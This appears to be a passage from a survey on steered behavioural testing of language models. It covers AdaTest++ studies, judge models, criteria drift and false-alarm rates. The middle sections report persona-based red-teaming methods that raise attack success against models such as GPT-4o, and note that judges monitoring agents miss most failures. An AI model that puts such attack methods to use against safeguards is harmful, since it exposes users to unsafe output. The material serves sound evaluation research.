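| Write a test using the template [sentence with a gap], such as [example] | "What are the most popular activities in {specific place}", with "San Francisco" among the examples | Varying one detail while the rest of the sentence stays fixed |
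| Write tests similar to the selected tests saved below | The same words, followed by tests that the tester has picked | Following up a few chosen failures |
| Give a list of the different types of tests in [subject area] | "Give me a list of controversial topics on Reddit" | Finding new topics |

In the request about female priests, a template that asked for news made the generated sentences factual, so a sentiment classifier should label them "neutral". Without such a template, a generator writing about a contested subject easily produces praise or complaint, which makes the right label less obvious. The classifier failed on two of the factual sentences.

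The template for similar tests uses the same mechanism as the original AdaTest, but the tester chooses the examples. This partly addresses the complaint about hidden similarity, because the tester can swap one example for another, ask again and see how the output changes, but still can't see why it changes.

### Half an hour with AdaTest++

Six practitioners from a large technology company, including software engineers and project managers, then used the finished tool. All had used generative models before. Three had worked with machine learning for more than five years, two had for between one and five years, and one had never worked with it. After an introduction of about 20 minutes, each worked alone on one of two tasks for 30 minutes.

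Rastogi and colleagues assigned the tasks at random, three testers to each. In the first task, testers looked for identity-related bias in Microsoft's sentiment classifier. They started with 13 topics, such as age, ability and body type, and with a few known failures, including a negative label for "I am a garbage collector." In the second, testers looked for questions that the GPT-3 bot answered wrongly, and started with only two examples. GPT-3 was also the test generator.

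The researchers put the rate at 0.83 failures a minute, about half of the 1.67 tests that testers saved. (The averages in their own table work out at 0.79.) That is within the range for AdaTest's earlier user study, in which testers had an easier start, with a set topic and some tests already in it. The failures came from every method that the tool offers:

| Average failures per tester | Sentiment classifier | Question-answering bot |
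|---|---|---|
| Written by the tester | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Generated as similar to existing tests | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Generated from a description or phrase | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| Generated from a sentence with a gap | 0 | 6.0 |
| All failures, as reported | 27.6 | 19.6 |

The researchers counted 80% of the failing tests in the sentiment task and 64% in the bot task as written by the generator. In both tasks, 37% of the failing tests came directly from the new templates. Testers relied more on their own sentences in the first half of a session and more on templates in the second, possibly because they needed practice before the templates became useful.

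Testers wrote a larger share of the failing tests themselves in the bot task, where GPT-3 was both the test generator and the model being tested. Blind spots shared by generator and target could explain this, but so could the lack of starting topics, which left testers to draw ideas from their surroundings and habits. One saw a children's maths book nearby and typed in simple sums. Another asked about the best restaurant in Seattle, a question they often put to a search engine.

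The six testers created 27 topics of their own, and only two of these overlapped. The tasks were so different that a topic was unlikely to recur across them, so the useful comparison is among the three people on each task. Even so, the result fits the earlier finding by Bhatt and colleagues that what a team learns about a model depends heavily on who tests it.

The request box made it easy for testers to reuse a successful idea on another topic. One tester noticed that the classifier labelled neutral explanations of stigmatised situations as negative. A request for explanatory sentences that mention someone's criminal history produced eight failures. The tester then applied the same idea to religion, asking for sentences that clear up confusion about a person's behaviour.

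The templates only help testers who can put what they suspect into words, and testers never turned some of their ideas into requests. One tester looking for religious bias said there was "a goldmine in here somewhere" but couldn't find the wording to reach it, because the sentence had to be about a sensitive subject and still be factual enough to count as "neutral". Others explained a hunch aloud and then wrote the tests themselves instead of asking the generator.

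The study shows that, after a short introduction, practitioners can write requests that expose failures, and it describes in detail where they get stuck. Because all six testers used AdaTest++, it can't show how many failures they would have found with the original AdaTest or with no generator at all. The 37% doesn't measure what the templates added, because without them testers would have used the time differently and presumably found other failures. But it also leaves out failures that testers found indirectly, by building on a test that a template had produced. Rastogi and colleagues call for quantitative research on each part of the tool.

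In the bot task, testers with more experience of AI found more failures, but in the sentiment task they did not. Three testers per task are also too few to show whether experience matters. If it made no difference, the number of failures three testers found would still match their order of experience one time in six. Experience may still help, since the 13 ready-made topics in the sentiment task could have given the less experienced testers some of the ideas that experience would otherwise supply.

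### Looking for evidence on the other side

Testers who had a hypothesis often looked only for tests that would support it. Rastogi and colleagues considered this confirmation bias a significant problem in the sessions.

One of Rastogi and colleagues' examples is the request in the table for sentences showing bias against Mormons. The tester wanted to know whether the classifier was biased against Mormons, but a sentence that expresses hostility may well deserve a negative label. If every label came out negative, the tester couldn't tell whether the mention of Mormons or the hostility had caused it. Rastogi and colleagues point out that the tester should also have asked for unbiased sentences about Mormons.

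Two testers thought the bot couldn't do simple arithmetic, and they didn't save the sums it got right. One of them kept adding terms such as "+ 5" to the same sum until the answer was wrong. This is a good way to find a failure, but if the tester discards the shorter sums, anyone who opens the topic later will think the bot fails at arithmetic in general, when it may fail only on longer sums.

AdaTest's preference for likely failures probably makes the habit worse, since a tester reads few passing tests to begin with. AdaTest++ has no special function for seeking the opposite kind of evidence, but an ordinary request can do it. Take the specialist's suspicion that good news followed by bad news confuses the classifier. A tester could ask for three batches:

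- *Good news, then bad news, on many subjects.* If the classifier gets most of these right, the hypothesis is wrong or too broad.
- *The same sentences with the halves swapped.* If the classifier gets these wrong too, the order of the halves isn't the cause.
- *The bad news alone.* If "I wasn't invited" also comes out as positive, the wedding had nothing to do with the error.

The tester should save the passes as well as the failures. A failure rate of nine in ten in the first batch and one in ten in the others would support the hypothesis well, but nine failures with no record of the passes would fit almost any explanation.

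A tester has to state this explicitly, because language models have the same bias. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested eleven models on a psychology task in which the player proposes three numbers, is told whether they fit a hidden rule, and tries to guess the rule. If the rule is "any rising numbers" and the player believes it is "even numbers", proposing 2, 4, 6 gets a yes but doesn't reveal the mistake. Proposing 1, 3, 5 would reveal it, because those numbers also get a yes even though they break the player's guess. The models often proposed numbers that fitted their guess.

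Adding a sentence or two of instructions developed for people, such as a reminder to consider counterexamples, raised the average share of rules that the models discovered from 42% to 56%. The models were working alone on number puzzles, so the experiment didn't test whether the same instructions would help a generator write better tests for a person to judge.

### Writing as someone else

A request can also include a persona, which is a short description of a person. The generator then writes its tests as that person might. Most of the evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to bring out harmful or otherwise unwanted behaviour. Testers expect the target model to produce nothing unsafe, so every successful attack counts as a failure of the model.

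In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) first tried personas without human testers. They started with RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites a set of harmful requests using categories of risk and styles of attack, and added a persona to the rewriting instructions. Some personas were expert red-teamers with a relevant profession and skills. Others were everyday users, described by details such as family, religion and income. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them and judged the answers.

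The researchers wrote four personas by hand and also let GPT-4o invent new ones during the run. GPT-4o scored each invented persona from 0 to 1 on how well it suited the request, and the program kept the new persona if its score was at least as high as the current one's.

In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on six target models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, again with GPT-4o as generator and judge. The first two columns of figures show the share of attacks that succeeded. The last shows how much the wording varied from one attack to another, with higher figures meaning more variety.

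| Persona added to RainbowPlus | GPT-4o alone, 2025 | Average of six models, 2026 | Variety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist (expert) | 18% | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 28% | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother (everyday) | 13% | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor (everyday) | 13% | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 22.3% | 0.632 |
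| Invented everyday users | 15% | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas raised the success rate in both experiments. The two fixed everyday personas had a small advantage on GPT-4o in 2025, but across six models they did slightly worse than no persona. Inventing a new persona for each request avoided the repetition that comes from reusing one. But a score based on repeated words can't show whether two attacks expose different faults.

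Deng and colleagues suggest that giving a persona an explicit motive makes its attacks more likely to succeed, while adding details of daily life makes them more varied. This is plausible, but their expert and everyday personas differed in motive, in daily detail and in several other ways. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare pairs of personas that differ only in motive.

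They also built a version for people to use and tried it with 11 practitioners who evaluate or red-team generative models for a living. Each spent about 10 minutes rewriting prompts by hand, 10 minutes with automatic rewriting by category and style, and 30 minutes writing personas and editing the resulting prompts. Everyone worked in the same order, so the study can't separate the benefit of personas from the effects of practice or fatigue.

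All but one of the practitioners wrote a persona based on themselves, usually with hobbies and details of their background. When they invented someone else, they focused on expertise and skills. Practitioners writing as themselves were more reluctant to pursue harmful content. One explained, "Writing 'I' felt too close and I kept pulling back." An invented character may therefore help a tester keep probing an unpleasant subject, but it also moves the tests further from what the tester would really ask.

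Practitioners who made more edits to the generated prompts tended to have more successful attacks (correlation 0.79), while those who wrote more personas tended to have fewer (−0.68). One practitioner wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times. Another wrote the most personas, made three edits and had no recorded successes, though the paper elsewhere describes one of this person's edited prompts as successful.

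Deng and colleagues take this as a reason to refine prompts instead of writing more personas. The advice is reasonable, but the numbers alone don't establish it. Each edit gave the tester another chance to succeed, and writing a new persona left less time for editing. With only 11 people, the first correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.94.

The practitioners valued the generated prompts and suggestions mostly as a source of ideas. Several used a suggestion to think of an approach it did not contain, and some revised the persona. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, a study with 71 testers, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) found that suggestions broadened what people explored but sometimes narrowed what they tried next.

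Personas can become caricatures. One practitioner said that most of the generated prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group. Deng and colleagues advise testers to describe a persona's circumstances, such as working nights or caring for a parent, rather than supposed group traits, and to involve people from the group when the stakes are high. They also recommend reporting the personas that exposed no failures, because readers may otherwise take the results as a ranking of which groups make the best attackers, when the purpose is to check whether a model's safeguards work equally well whoever is asking.

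### What testers are told to look for

Organisers usually tell testers what to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. People carried out 38 of them, and the rest were automated. Some instructions were only to find bad behaviour of any kind, while others specified a single risk and its subcategories. The instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words.

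To see whether such differences matter, the researchers took five real sets of instructions written for human red-teamers by organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, body and mind) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The most general versions named only the kind of harm, while the most detailed named one specific example of it.

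No people took part in the experiment itself. GLM-4.7-Flash followed each set of instructions to write 100 attacks and refined them against each of five target models using a fixed procedure. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged the responses. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced a usable result.

Naming the harm more precisely did not reliably make attacks more successful. Overall, 18.3% of attacks succeeded with the most general instructions, 16.1% with the middle level and 17.3% with the most detailed. The slight rise from the middle level to the most detailed came entirely from psychological harm, for which the most detailed instructions worked best. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell as the instructions became more detailed. A narrow instruction may concentrate the search on something the target model already refuses reliably, while a broad one lets the attacker look for weaknesses elsewhere.

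Instructions that included examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Instructions that defined harm succeeded less often than those that did not (15.1% against 18.7%). Short and long instructions both did better than those of medium length. These comparisons are weaker evidence because the researchers did not vary the three features independently. The examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so other differences between those texts could explain the results. The main patterns still appeared when the researchers used a more capable model as attacker and as target.

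Four features of the instructions (level of detail, length, examples and definitions) explained only about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. But the kind of harm that the instructions named mattered almost as much as the choice of target model. The researchers estimated that a typical change in the kind of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target.

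People may respond to instructions differently from a model, and Feffer and colleagues hope that others will run the experiment with human testers. In the AdaTest++ sessions, practitioners who started with 13 topics chose from them and did no open exploration, while those without topics began with school sums and restaurants. A list may therefore help testers find failures on the subjects it names, as CheckList's list of capabilities did, but draw their attention away from other subjects.

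Feffer and colleagues argue that teams should publish the instructions they give testers along with the results, or at least describe the instructions where the full text could help attackers. Without the instructions, if testers found few failures on a subject, readers can't tell whether the model handles it well or nobody asked the testers to examine it.

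## How a test is judged valid and an answer judged wrong

For every test they review, testers must judge whether its expectation is right and whether the target model's answer meets it. AdaTest's testers make both judgments at once when they accept a suggestion from the top of the list, but either judgment can be wrong on its own. The table shows two of GPT-3's suggestions from the sentiment example, both of which forbid the label "negative".

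| Test | Classifier returns "negative" | Classifier returns "neutral" |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a racial minority" (valid) | Real failure | Real pass |
| "I am tired of being silenced" (invalid) | False failure: the answer is right | False pass: the answer is wrong |

AdaTest sorts tests by failure score, so a false failure appears near the top of the list, and higher still when the classifier is very confident in its correct answer. Testers can see it there and reject it, but they are unlikely to notice a false pass, because its low score puts it at the bottom. If a tester corrects the second test to expect "negative", the same sentence becomes a valid test and can expose the fault.

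With a classifier, only the first judgment takes any thought. Once the expectation is right, a program can compare it with the label.

### Answers with no single right wording

When a model writes free text, the program has no label to compare, so testers check properties of the answer, as with the email assistant's shortened drafts. In their post on that assistant, Ribeiro and Lundberg suggest that when a user asks for an emoji, the new draft should match the old one except for the emoji, and ordinary code can check this. In a similar check for translation from their AdaTest paper, the Portuguese for "The cake's icing" must not contain "cereja", the word for cherry.

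Code is reliable when answers have a fixed form. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a study of stereotypes in model outputs, text-matching rules identified the model's choice in four structured tasks, such as question answering. The researchers read 200 of these responses and agreed with the rules on 98.5%. All three errors came from one task, in which the rules looked for overlapping text and matched the wrong option.

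A tester can also put a known answer in the input. Ribeiro and Lundberg had ChatGPT reword the reminder "Don't forget to water the plants" ten times and write emails that each contained one version. The assistant then had to list the action items in each email. A correct list would mention watering the plants, whatever else it contained. For four of the ten emails, the assistant replied that there were no action items.

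A property check can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is good. A translation without "cereja" may still get "cake" wrong, and a to-do list that mentions the plants may leave out everything else. Some properties, such as politeness, also need a reader to judge them.

A judge model can read the answers and decide which are wrong. Ribeiro and Lundberg turned each property into a yes-or-no question for ChatGPT, such as whether a reply was a polite way of saying no, and asked for a reason when the answer was no. By this check, the assistant failed on 53.3% of 60 emails. A person had to read the failures to learn that most had nothing to do with politeness, because ChatGPT had not written a reply at all.

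Ribeiro and Lundberg defend using ChatGPT to grade ChatGPT, which can look circular, by arguing that judging a text is often easier than writing one. A writer has to plan a text that is short, complete and polite all at once, whereas a judge can check a finished text for one property at a time. In a toy example, ChatGPT failed to write a text that began with an adverb but could tell whether a text began with one. However, GPT-4 couldn't reliably pick the better of two solutions to a quadratic equation, even when it could solve the equation itself. A tester therefore has to try the judge on each property first. For example, Ribeiro and Lundberg altered shortened emails so that their meaning changed, and checked that the judge detected the change.

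Ribeiro and Lundberg want a judge to be right when it reports a failure, even if it misses other failures. Tests never cover everything, so a missed failure only makes them a little less thorough, but frequent false alarms cast doubt on every failure the judge reports.

### Standards that shift during labelling

These checks depend on the tester already knowing what counts as wrong, but testers often work that out only by labelling. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) named this problem concept evolution in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. A person's idea of a category changes as they label examples, which can make their labels inconsistent.

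*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) describes an experiment in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, the experts gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times. Random mistakes would change about as many labels in one direction as in the other. For six of the nine experts, statistically significantly more labels changed in one direction, which suggests that their idea of the category had changed.

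Kulesza and colleagues proposed a remedy called structured labelling, which lets people sort examples into named groups within each category. Someone deciding which pages are about cats might put lions and cat posters in separate groups, then move a whole group from "cat" to "not cat" after making up their mind. People who used structured labelling revised their labels more often but labelled more consistently.

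Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues found much the same with people who grade language-model outputs, and called it criteria drift (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). Their tool, EvalGen, helps developers create automatic checks. GPT-4 proposes criteria, and the developer edits them. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for a judge model, while the developer grades some outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches those grades.

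Nine practitioners, all experienced in building products on language models, used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. Five practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them had a criterion that the extracted names must be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with a name that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

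Shankar and colleagues describe a circular process in which people need criteria to grade outputs but discover those criteria by grading. One participant said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Another gave some outputs a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues doubt that longer sessions would make the criteria stable, since the criteria changed in response to the model's outputs and a new model would produce different ones. Their sessions were too short to test this. *Agile Deliberation*, by Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, starts from a similar finding. Their interviews with content moderation experts showed that people often begin with a vague idea of what they want an image classifier to detect and refine it as they go.

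This drift comes partly from learning, but leniency may also play a part. The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns moved the standard toward what the model was already doing. A tester who loosens the standard like this halfway through a session will count fewer failures in the second half even though the target model is the same, so the tester should regrade the earlier answers.

A few grades also don't guarantee a good automatic check. In a separate experiment, Shankar and colleagues graded 100 product descriptions themselves and gave EvalGen 16 of the grades. The four checks it selected caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions (73%) but also failed about 20 of the 51 good ones (39%). SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without asking anyone, used nine checks, which caught only 49% of the bad descriptions and also failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical conversations,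 both tools missed two-thirds of the bad outputs.

### What the "Not sure" label exposed

AdaTest offered only "Pass" and "Fail", so testers had to choose one even while they were still working out what should count as a pass. Rastogi and colleagues gave this as one reason for adding "Not sure" to AdaTest++. They also expected people to disagree about socially sensitive text, and knew that no task description covers every input. AdaTest++ puts the unsure tests in a separate folder, where the tester can review them together.

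The three people testing the sentiment classifier marked an average of 1.6 tests each as "Not sure", about 3% of the tests they saved. The doubtful cases included "She is an illegal immigrant", which the classifier labelled negative, and "She is a single mother who is working to support her children", which it labelled positive. Both sentences state a fact, so "neutral" is defensible, but so is a label that reflects how readers would feel about the situation. The task description didn't specify which standard the classifier should follow.

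The three people testing the question-answering bot were unsure more often, about an average of 6.3 tests each, or about 13%. Their instructions defined a failure as an answer that was very likely to be false, and allowed "I don't know" or "It depends" where a question had no clear answer. This left it unclear whether the bot could offer an opinion. Testers were unsure whether naming the Alps as the most popular place for a skiing holiday was a failure, but they recorded "The best band is probably Radiohead" as one. One tester told the bot that 2 times 8 is 18 and 3 times 8 is 27, then asked for 4 times 8. The bot answered 32, which is correct arithmetic, but the pattern in the question gives 36.

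The bot's failure rate on the saved tests would be 42% if all the unsure answers were acceptable and 55% if none were. Only someone who decides what the bot is for can narrow that range. Rastogi and colleagues therefore suggest that an application's developers take part in such testing before release and use the unsure cases to complete the task description.

### When testers disagree

Two people can also be sure and still disagree. All of Shankar and colleagues' participants had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the # symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the symbol and so matched only the second participant's grades. More grading by the first participant could not have helped,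 because every candidate check was based on the same interpretation of the criterion.

Neither participant was careless. Testers would withdraw a careless label on a second look, such as accepting the test about being silenced because it was near the top of the list. When the behaviour itself is contested, both testers stand by their labels and can give reasons. To tell the two situations apart, a team can have testers relabel a few tests some days later without seeing their first labels, then ask for reasons wherever two testers still differ.

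It also helps to check which responses raters disagree on. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students rated 100 model responses from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse). They gave the same score to 56% of all the responses, but to only 18% of the 11 from GPT-4o. Careless mistakes should be spread more evenly, so something about GPT-4o's responses probably divided the raters, although 11 responses is a small sample.

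*Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) points out that even seemingly simple concepts are hard to define fully, and that people fill the gaps differently. The usual remedies for careless work, such as screening out "poor" workers, don't resolve the resulting disagreements over labels and can penalise honest workers.

Sometimes a team can settle the question by adding a sentence to the criterion, as it could with Nike. In other cases, the right answer depends on whom the test concerns. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked progressives and conservatives to write political comments that a toxicity classifier wrongly flagged, some from their own side's perspective and some from the other's. Other people from each side then said whether they could see themselves posting the comments. They accepted comments written by their own side about twice as often as comments written by people imitating it. A tester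 may therefore be confident but wrong about what to expect from another group's speech. If a disagreement remains, the tester can weaken the expectation so that only outputs everyone rejects count as failures, or record the disagreement with the test.

### How closely judge models match people

How well a judge model can stand in for a person depends heavily on what it has to judge. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), which tests the memory of AI agents, the judge only had to decide whether an answer was correct, given a reference answer. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), it decided whether a response had a particular fault from a written list. In the human-rights study, GPT-4.1 used the same five-point scale as the two students. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judge models scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

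| Study | What the judge decided | Match with people |
|---|---|---|
| *AMA-Bench* | Whether an answer agrees with a reference | 92.7% of 300 answers |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a response shows a named fault | 86.7% of 180 comparisons |
| *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* | Position on a five-point scale | Same score as one student 80% of the time, and as the other 62% |
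| *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* | Quality of legal reasoning | Correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 |

The match gets worse as the question becomes more open-ended. The studies also used different judges and materials, so the table shows only a rough pattern.

A percentage of agreement can flatter a judge, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

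κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge agreed with people 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, which implies that about 54% agreement would have arisen by chance. People agreed with one another only slightly more often, 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.

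Human agreement isn't always a good measure of whether a judge is right. The two students in the human-rights study agreed with GPT-4.1, the judge, more often than with each other. This can happen when a judge's scores tend to fall between those of two people who read the scale differently, so it doesn't show that the judge is right. Almost all the differences were small, with the judge's score within one point of each student's at least 97% of the time.

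Judge models can also agree with each other and still match people poorly. In the legal study, all three judges ranked the set-ups under test in the same order, but their scores for individual cases correlated only weakly with the average of three human annotators' scores. The annotators agreed well on the ranking but less well on exact scores, which partly explains the weak correlation. A team that checks one judge model against another may learn only that the two score similarly.

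Answers to open questions are easier to judge against a reference answer. *RAVEL* (2026) compared a judge's preferences between pieces of writing with those of 36 trained annotators, then removed parts of the judge's instructions. The judge's agreement with the annotators depended more on having a high-quality reference text than on written criteria. Steered tests seldom come with reference answers because the tests are new, but a tester could write them for a few important cases.

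A judge that agrees closely with people can still mislead a team that uses it to compare two models. If the judge's scores slightly favour one model's style, they may match people's judgements on most answers and still show a difference in quality that doesn't exist. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that this risk can be greatest when agreement is high. The paper recommends never relying on a judge's scores alone, and correcting them with a sample that people have labelled.

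### False alarms when failures are rare

A judge that is right about 95% of all answers can be wrong about most of the failures it reports. Suppose a target model answers 1,000 valid tests. The judge catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good answers. The table compares a weak target with a strong one.

| | Target fails 20% of tests | Target fails 1% of tests |
|---|---|---|
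| Real failures | 200 | 10 |
| Real failures that the judge flags | 200 × 0.90 = 180 | 10 × 0.90 = 9 |
| Good answers | 800 | 990 |
| Good answers that the judge flags | 800 × 0.05 = 40 | 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 |
| Share of flags that are real | 180 / 220 = 82% | 9 / 58.5 = 15% |

The judge is equally accurate in both columns. But the strong target fails so rarely, and gives so many good answers that the judge could wrongly flag, that a tester would read about six or seven flagged answers for each real failure. All the tests in this example are valid. Invalid tests would add more false failures.

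In general, if π is the share of answers that are failures, s the share of failures that the judge flags, and f the share of good answers that it flags, then

share of flags that are real = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

At least half of a judge's flags are real only if s/f is at least (1 − π)/π, where s is the share of failures it flags, f is the share of correct answers it flags, and π is the share of answers that are failures. When 1% of answers are failures, the minimum is 99, a figure *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) also calculates for predicting violent crime. The judge in the example has a ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18, so at that failure rate most of its flags would be false.

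Real judges have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well models detect faulty references in academic papers. If 2% of references were faulty, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. By the formula above, GPT-5.1 was only about twice as likely to flag a faulty reference as a sound one. Some DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the faulty references, but an even smaller share of their flags would be right because they also flagged so many sound references.

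*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes 21 automatic checks at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for education. Once real failures became rare, a false-alarm rate of 1% was enough to overwhelm the analysts who reviewed the flags. For the most critical checks, the company now uses several judges and passes an answer if any of them does. If two judges like the one in the example made mistakes independently, both would flag about 8 of the 10 real failures and only 2 or 3 good answers. Judges tend to share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. MagicSchool also keeps a set of severe failures to make sure that the more lenient checks still catch them.

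If a team only wants to know how often the target fails, it can correct the judge's figure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out a correction that uses the judge's two error rates. With p as the share of answers that the judge flags, the estimate is

π = (p − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, the true rate of 1%. But a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. If the team believed f was 4.5% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 1.6%, and if they believed it was 5.5%, the estimate would be 0.4%. To estimate f to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 7,300 good answers. The correction also doesn't show which flags are correct.

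Some false alarms are useful to testers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that when experts reviewed wrongly flagged posts, most were borderline and few were plainly harmless. In behavioural testing, such cases would belong with the "Not sure" tests, because they show where the specification needs work.

Steered testing partly eases the problem by concentrating on inputs that the target is likely to fail, which raises π. But if a judge model supplies the failure score, a test whose answer it wrongly flags gets a high score, and may then go into the next prompt and lead to more tests that the judge gets wrong. Unless a tester rejects those tests first, the search would move toward inputs the judge gets wrong as readily as toward inputs the target gets wrong.

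Missed failures are harder to notice, because nobody reads the answers that the judge passes. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents that carried out transactions for customers caught only about 18% to 22% of failure patterns. Ribeiro and Lundberg prefer missed failures to false alarms. That makes sense while a tester is looking for bugs, since every real flag is still useful, but not when the team wants to declare a topic free of failures. A judge that misses four failures in five may flag none at all, and no formula can recover the true failure rate from zero flags. To estimate that rate, someone has to read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed.

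## How tests are organised, reused and turned into repairs

A tester who accepts a few suggestions every round soon has too many tests to read through. AdaTest keeps them in a test tree, which works like the folders on a computer. Each folder is a topic and can hold tests, further topics or both. Ribeiro and Lundberg tried showing the whole tree at once, but large trees became unmanageable, so AdaTest shows one folder at a time. The tester can open, rename and drag topics.

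In the sentiment example, the topic Sensitive gained subtopics for race and immigration because GPT-3 suggested sentences about them. The categories in CheckList's grid, by contrast, are fixed before testing starts. The two approaches can be combined, as in one of Ribeiro and Lundberg's trees, which has CheckList's capabilities as its top-level topics.

Narrow topics also improve GPT-3's suggestions, because the model bases them on the tests in the open folder. Seven sentences about undocumented workers make it much clearer what should come next than seven from a broad topic.

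GPT-3 can suggest topic names as well as tests, so a tester can fill a new branch by alternating between the two kinds of request, without writing any tests.

AdaTest shows roughly what the tester has searched. Next to each topic it draws one mark per test, positioned by failure score and coloured red if the target model fails the test. In AdaTest++, the topic tree stays on screen and also counts the passing and failing tests in each topic. Rastogi and colleagues wanted these counts to show how thoroughly testers had explored a topic and where the failures were. The counts alone can mislead, because forty tests may all be versions of one sentence, and a high share of failures may only mean that the tester spent longer hill climbing there. The tree also can't show a topic that nobody has created.

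### Sorting by meaning or by behaviour

Testers have to invent these topics while they are still searching, which Rastogi and colleagues name as one of the challenges of using AdaTest. This is difficult partly because a topic can sensibly group either inputs with similar meanings, such as sentences about disability, or cases in which the target model makes the same mistake. Testers of the GPT-3 question-answering bot grouped by behaviour when they made a topic for questions that the bot had restated instead of answering.

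Sorting tests by meaning often conflicts with sorting them by behaviour. For example, the sentiment classifier mislabelled neutral explanations of stigmatised situations. Sorting these by meaning puts the ones about criminal history and the ones about religion in unrelated folders, so someone who opened only one folder would think the problem was limited to that subject. They stay together if they are sorted by behaviour, but a team that wants to know how the classifier treats religion must then look in several folders.

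Topics based on meaning suit the generator better than topics based on behaviour, because its prompt contains the inputs, and questions that a bot happened to restate may have nothing visible in common. Topics based on behaviour also go out of date faster. If a new version of the bot stops restating questions, a folder of questions the old version restated becomes a set of unrelated tests, while a folder of arithmetic questions is still worth running. Sorting by meaning and recording the behaviour in a note on each test therefore seems best, although none of these studies compared the two arrangements.

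### Weaver's map of a subject

Testers who use past failures to choose their next tests tend to keep testing similar cases. In *Beyond Testers' Biases*, Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) argue that most tools help people write tests but not decide what to test. Their tool, Weaver, uses a language model to build a knowledge base, a collection of concepts joined by named relations.

1. The tester types a seed concept, such as "online toxicity".
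2. Weaver asks the language model for related concepts, using 25 relations from an existing knowledge base called ConceptNet. It asks for types of online toxicity, for example, and for its causes and the ways people carry it out. One answer is "spreading misinformation".
3. Weaver asks the same questions about the answers. This gives two layers, with about 500 concepts, in about half a minute.
4. Weaver recommends ten concepts. The tester can expand any of them, ask for more, add their own and choose which to test. AdaTest then helps to write the tests.

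The ten concepts should be relevant to the seed but different from one another. Weaver looks for the set G′ that maximises

w_E(G′) + α × w_V(G′)

Here w_E adds up the distances between the concepts' embeddings, w_V adds up their relevance, and α balances the two. Weaver estimates relevance by using GPT-2, an older language model, to score how natural it sounds to say that a concept often occurs in the context of the seed. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so Weaver starts with all the candidates and repeatedly drops the one that contributes least. For the seed "climate change", "rising sea levels" and "warmer sea surfaces" are both relevant but very similar in meaning, so Weaver may drop one of them and keep "waste management" instead.

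Yang and colleagues checked the knowledge bases against concepts that people had identified for four tasks, an average of 144 per task. The knowledge bases contained 90.6% of these concepts. Of 200 sampled links, 80.5% were valid. The missing concepts were mostly very specific, such as "old photo" for hateful memes, or combinations, such as the use of fossil fuels in developing countries.

In the user study, 20 graduate students tested ChatGPT as a classifier that decides whether a sentence is for, against or neutral towards feminism or action on climate change. Each student tested one topic with Weaver and the other without it, and had AdaTest's suggestions both times. They had 25 minutes for testing, then five minutes to choose concepts worth testing later.

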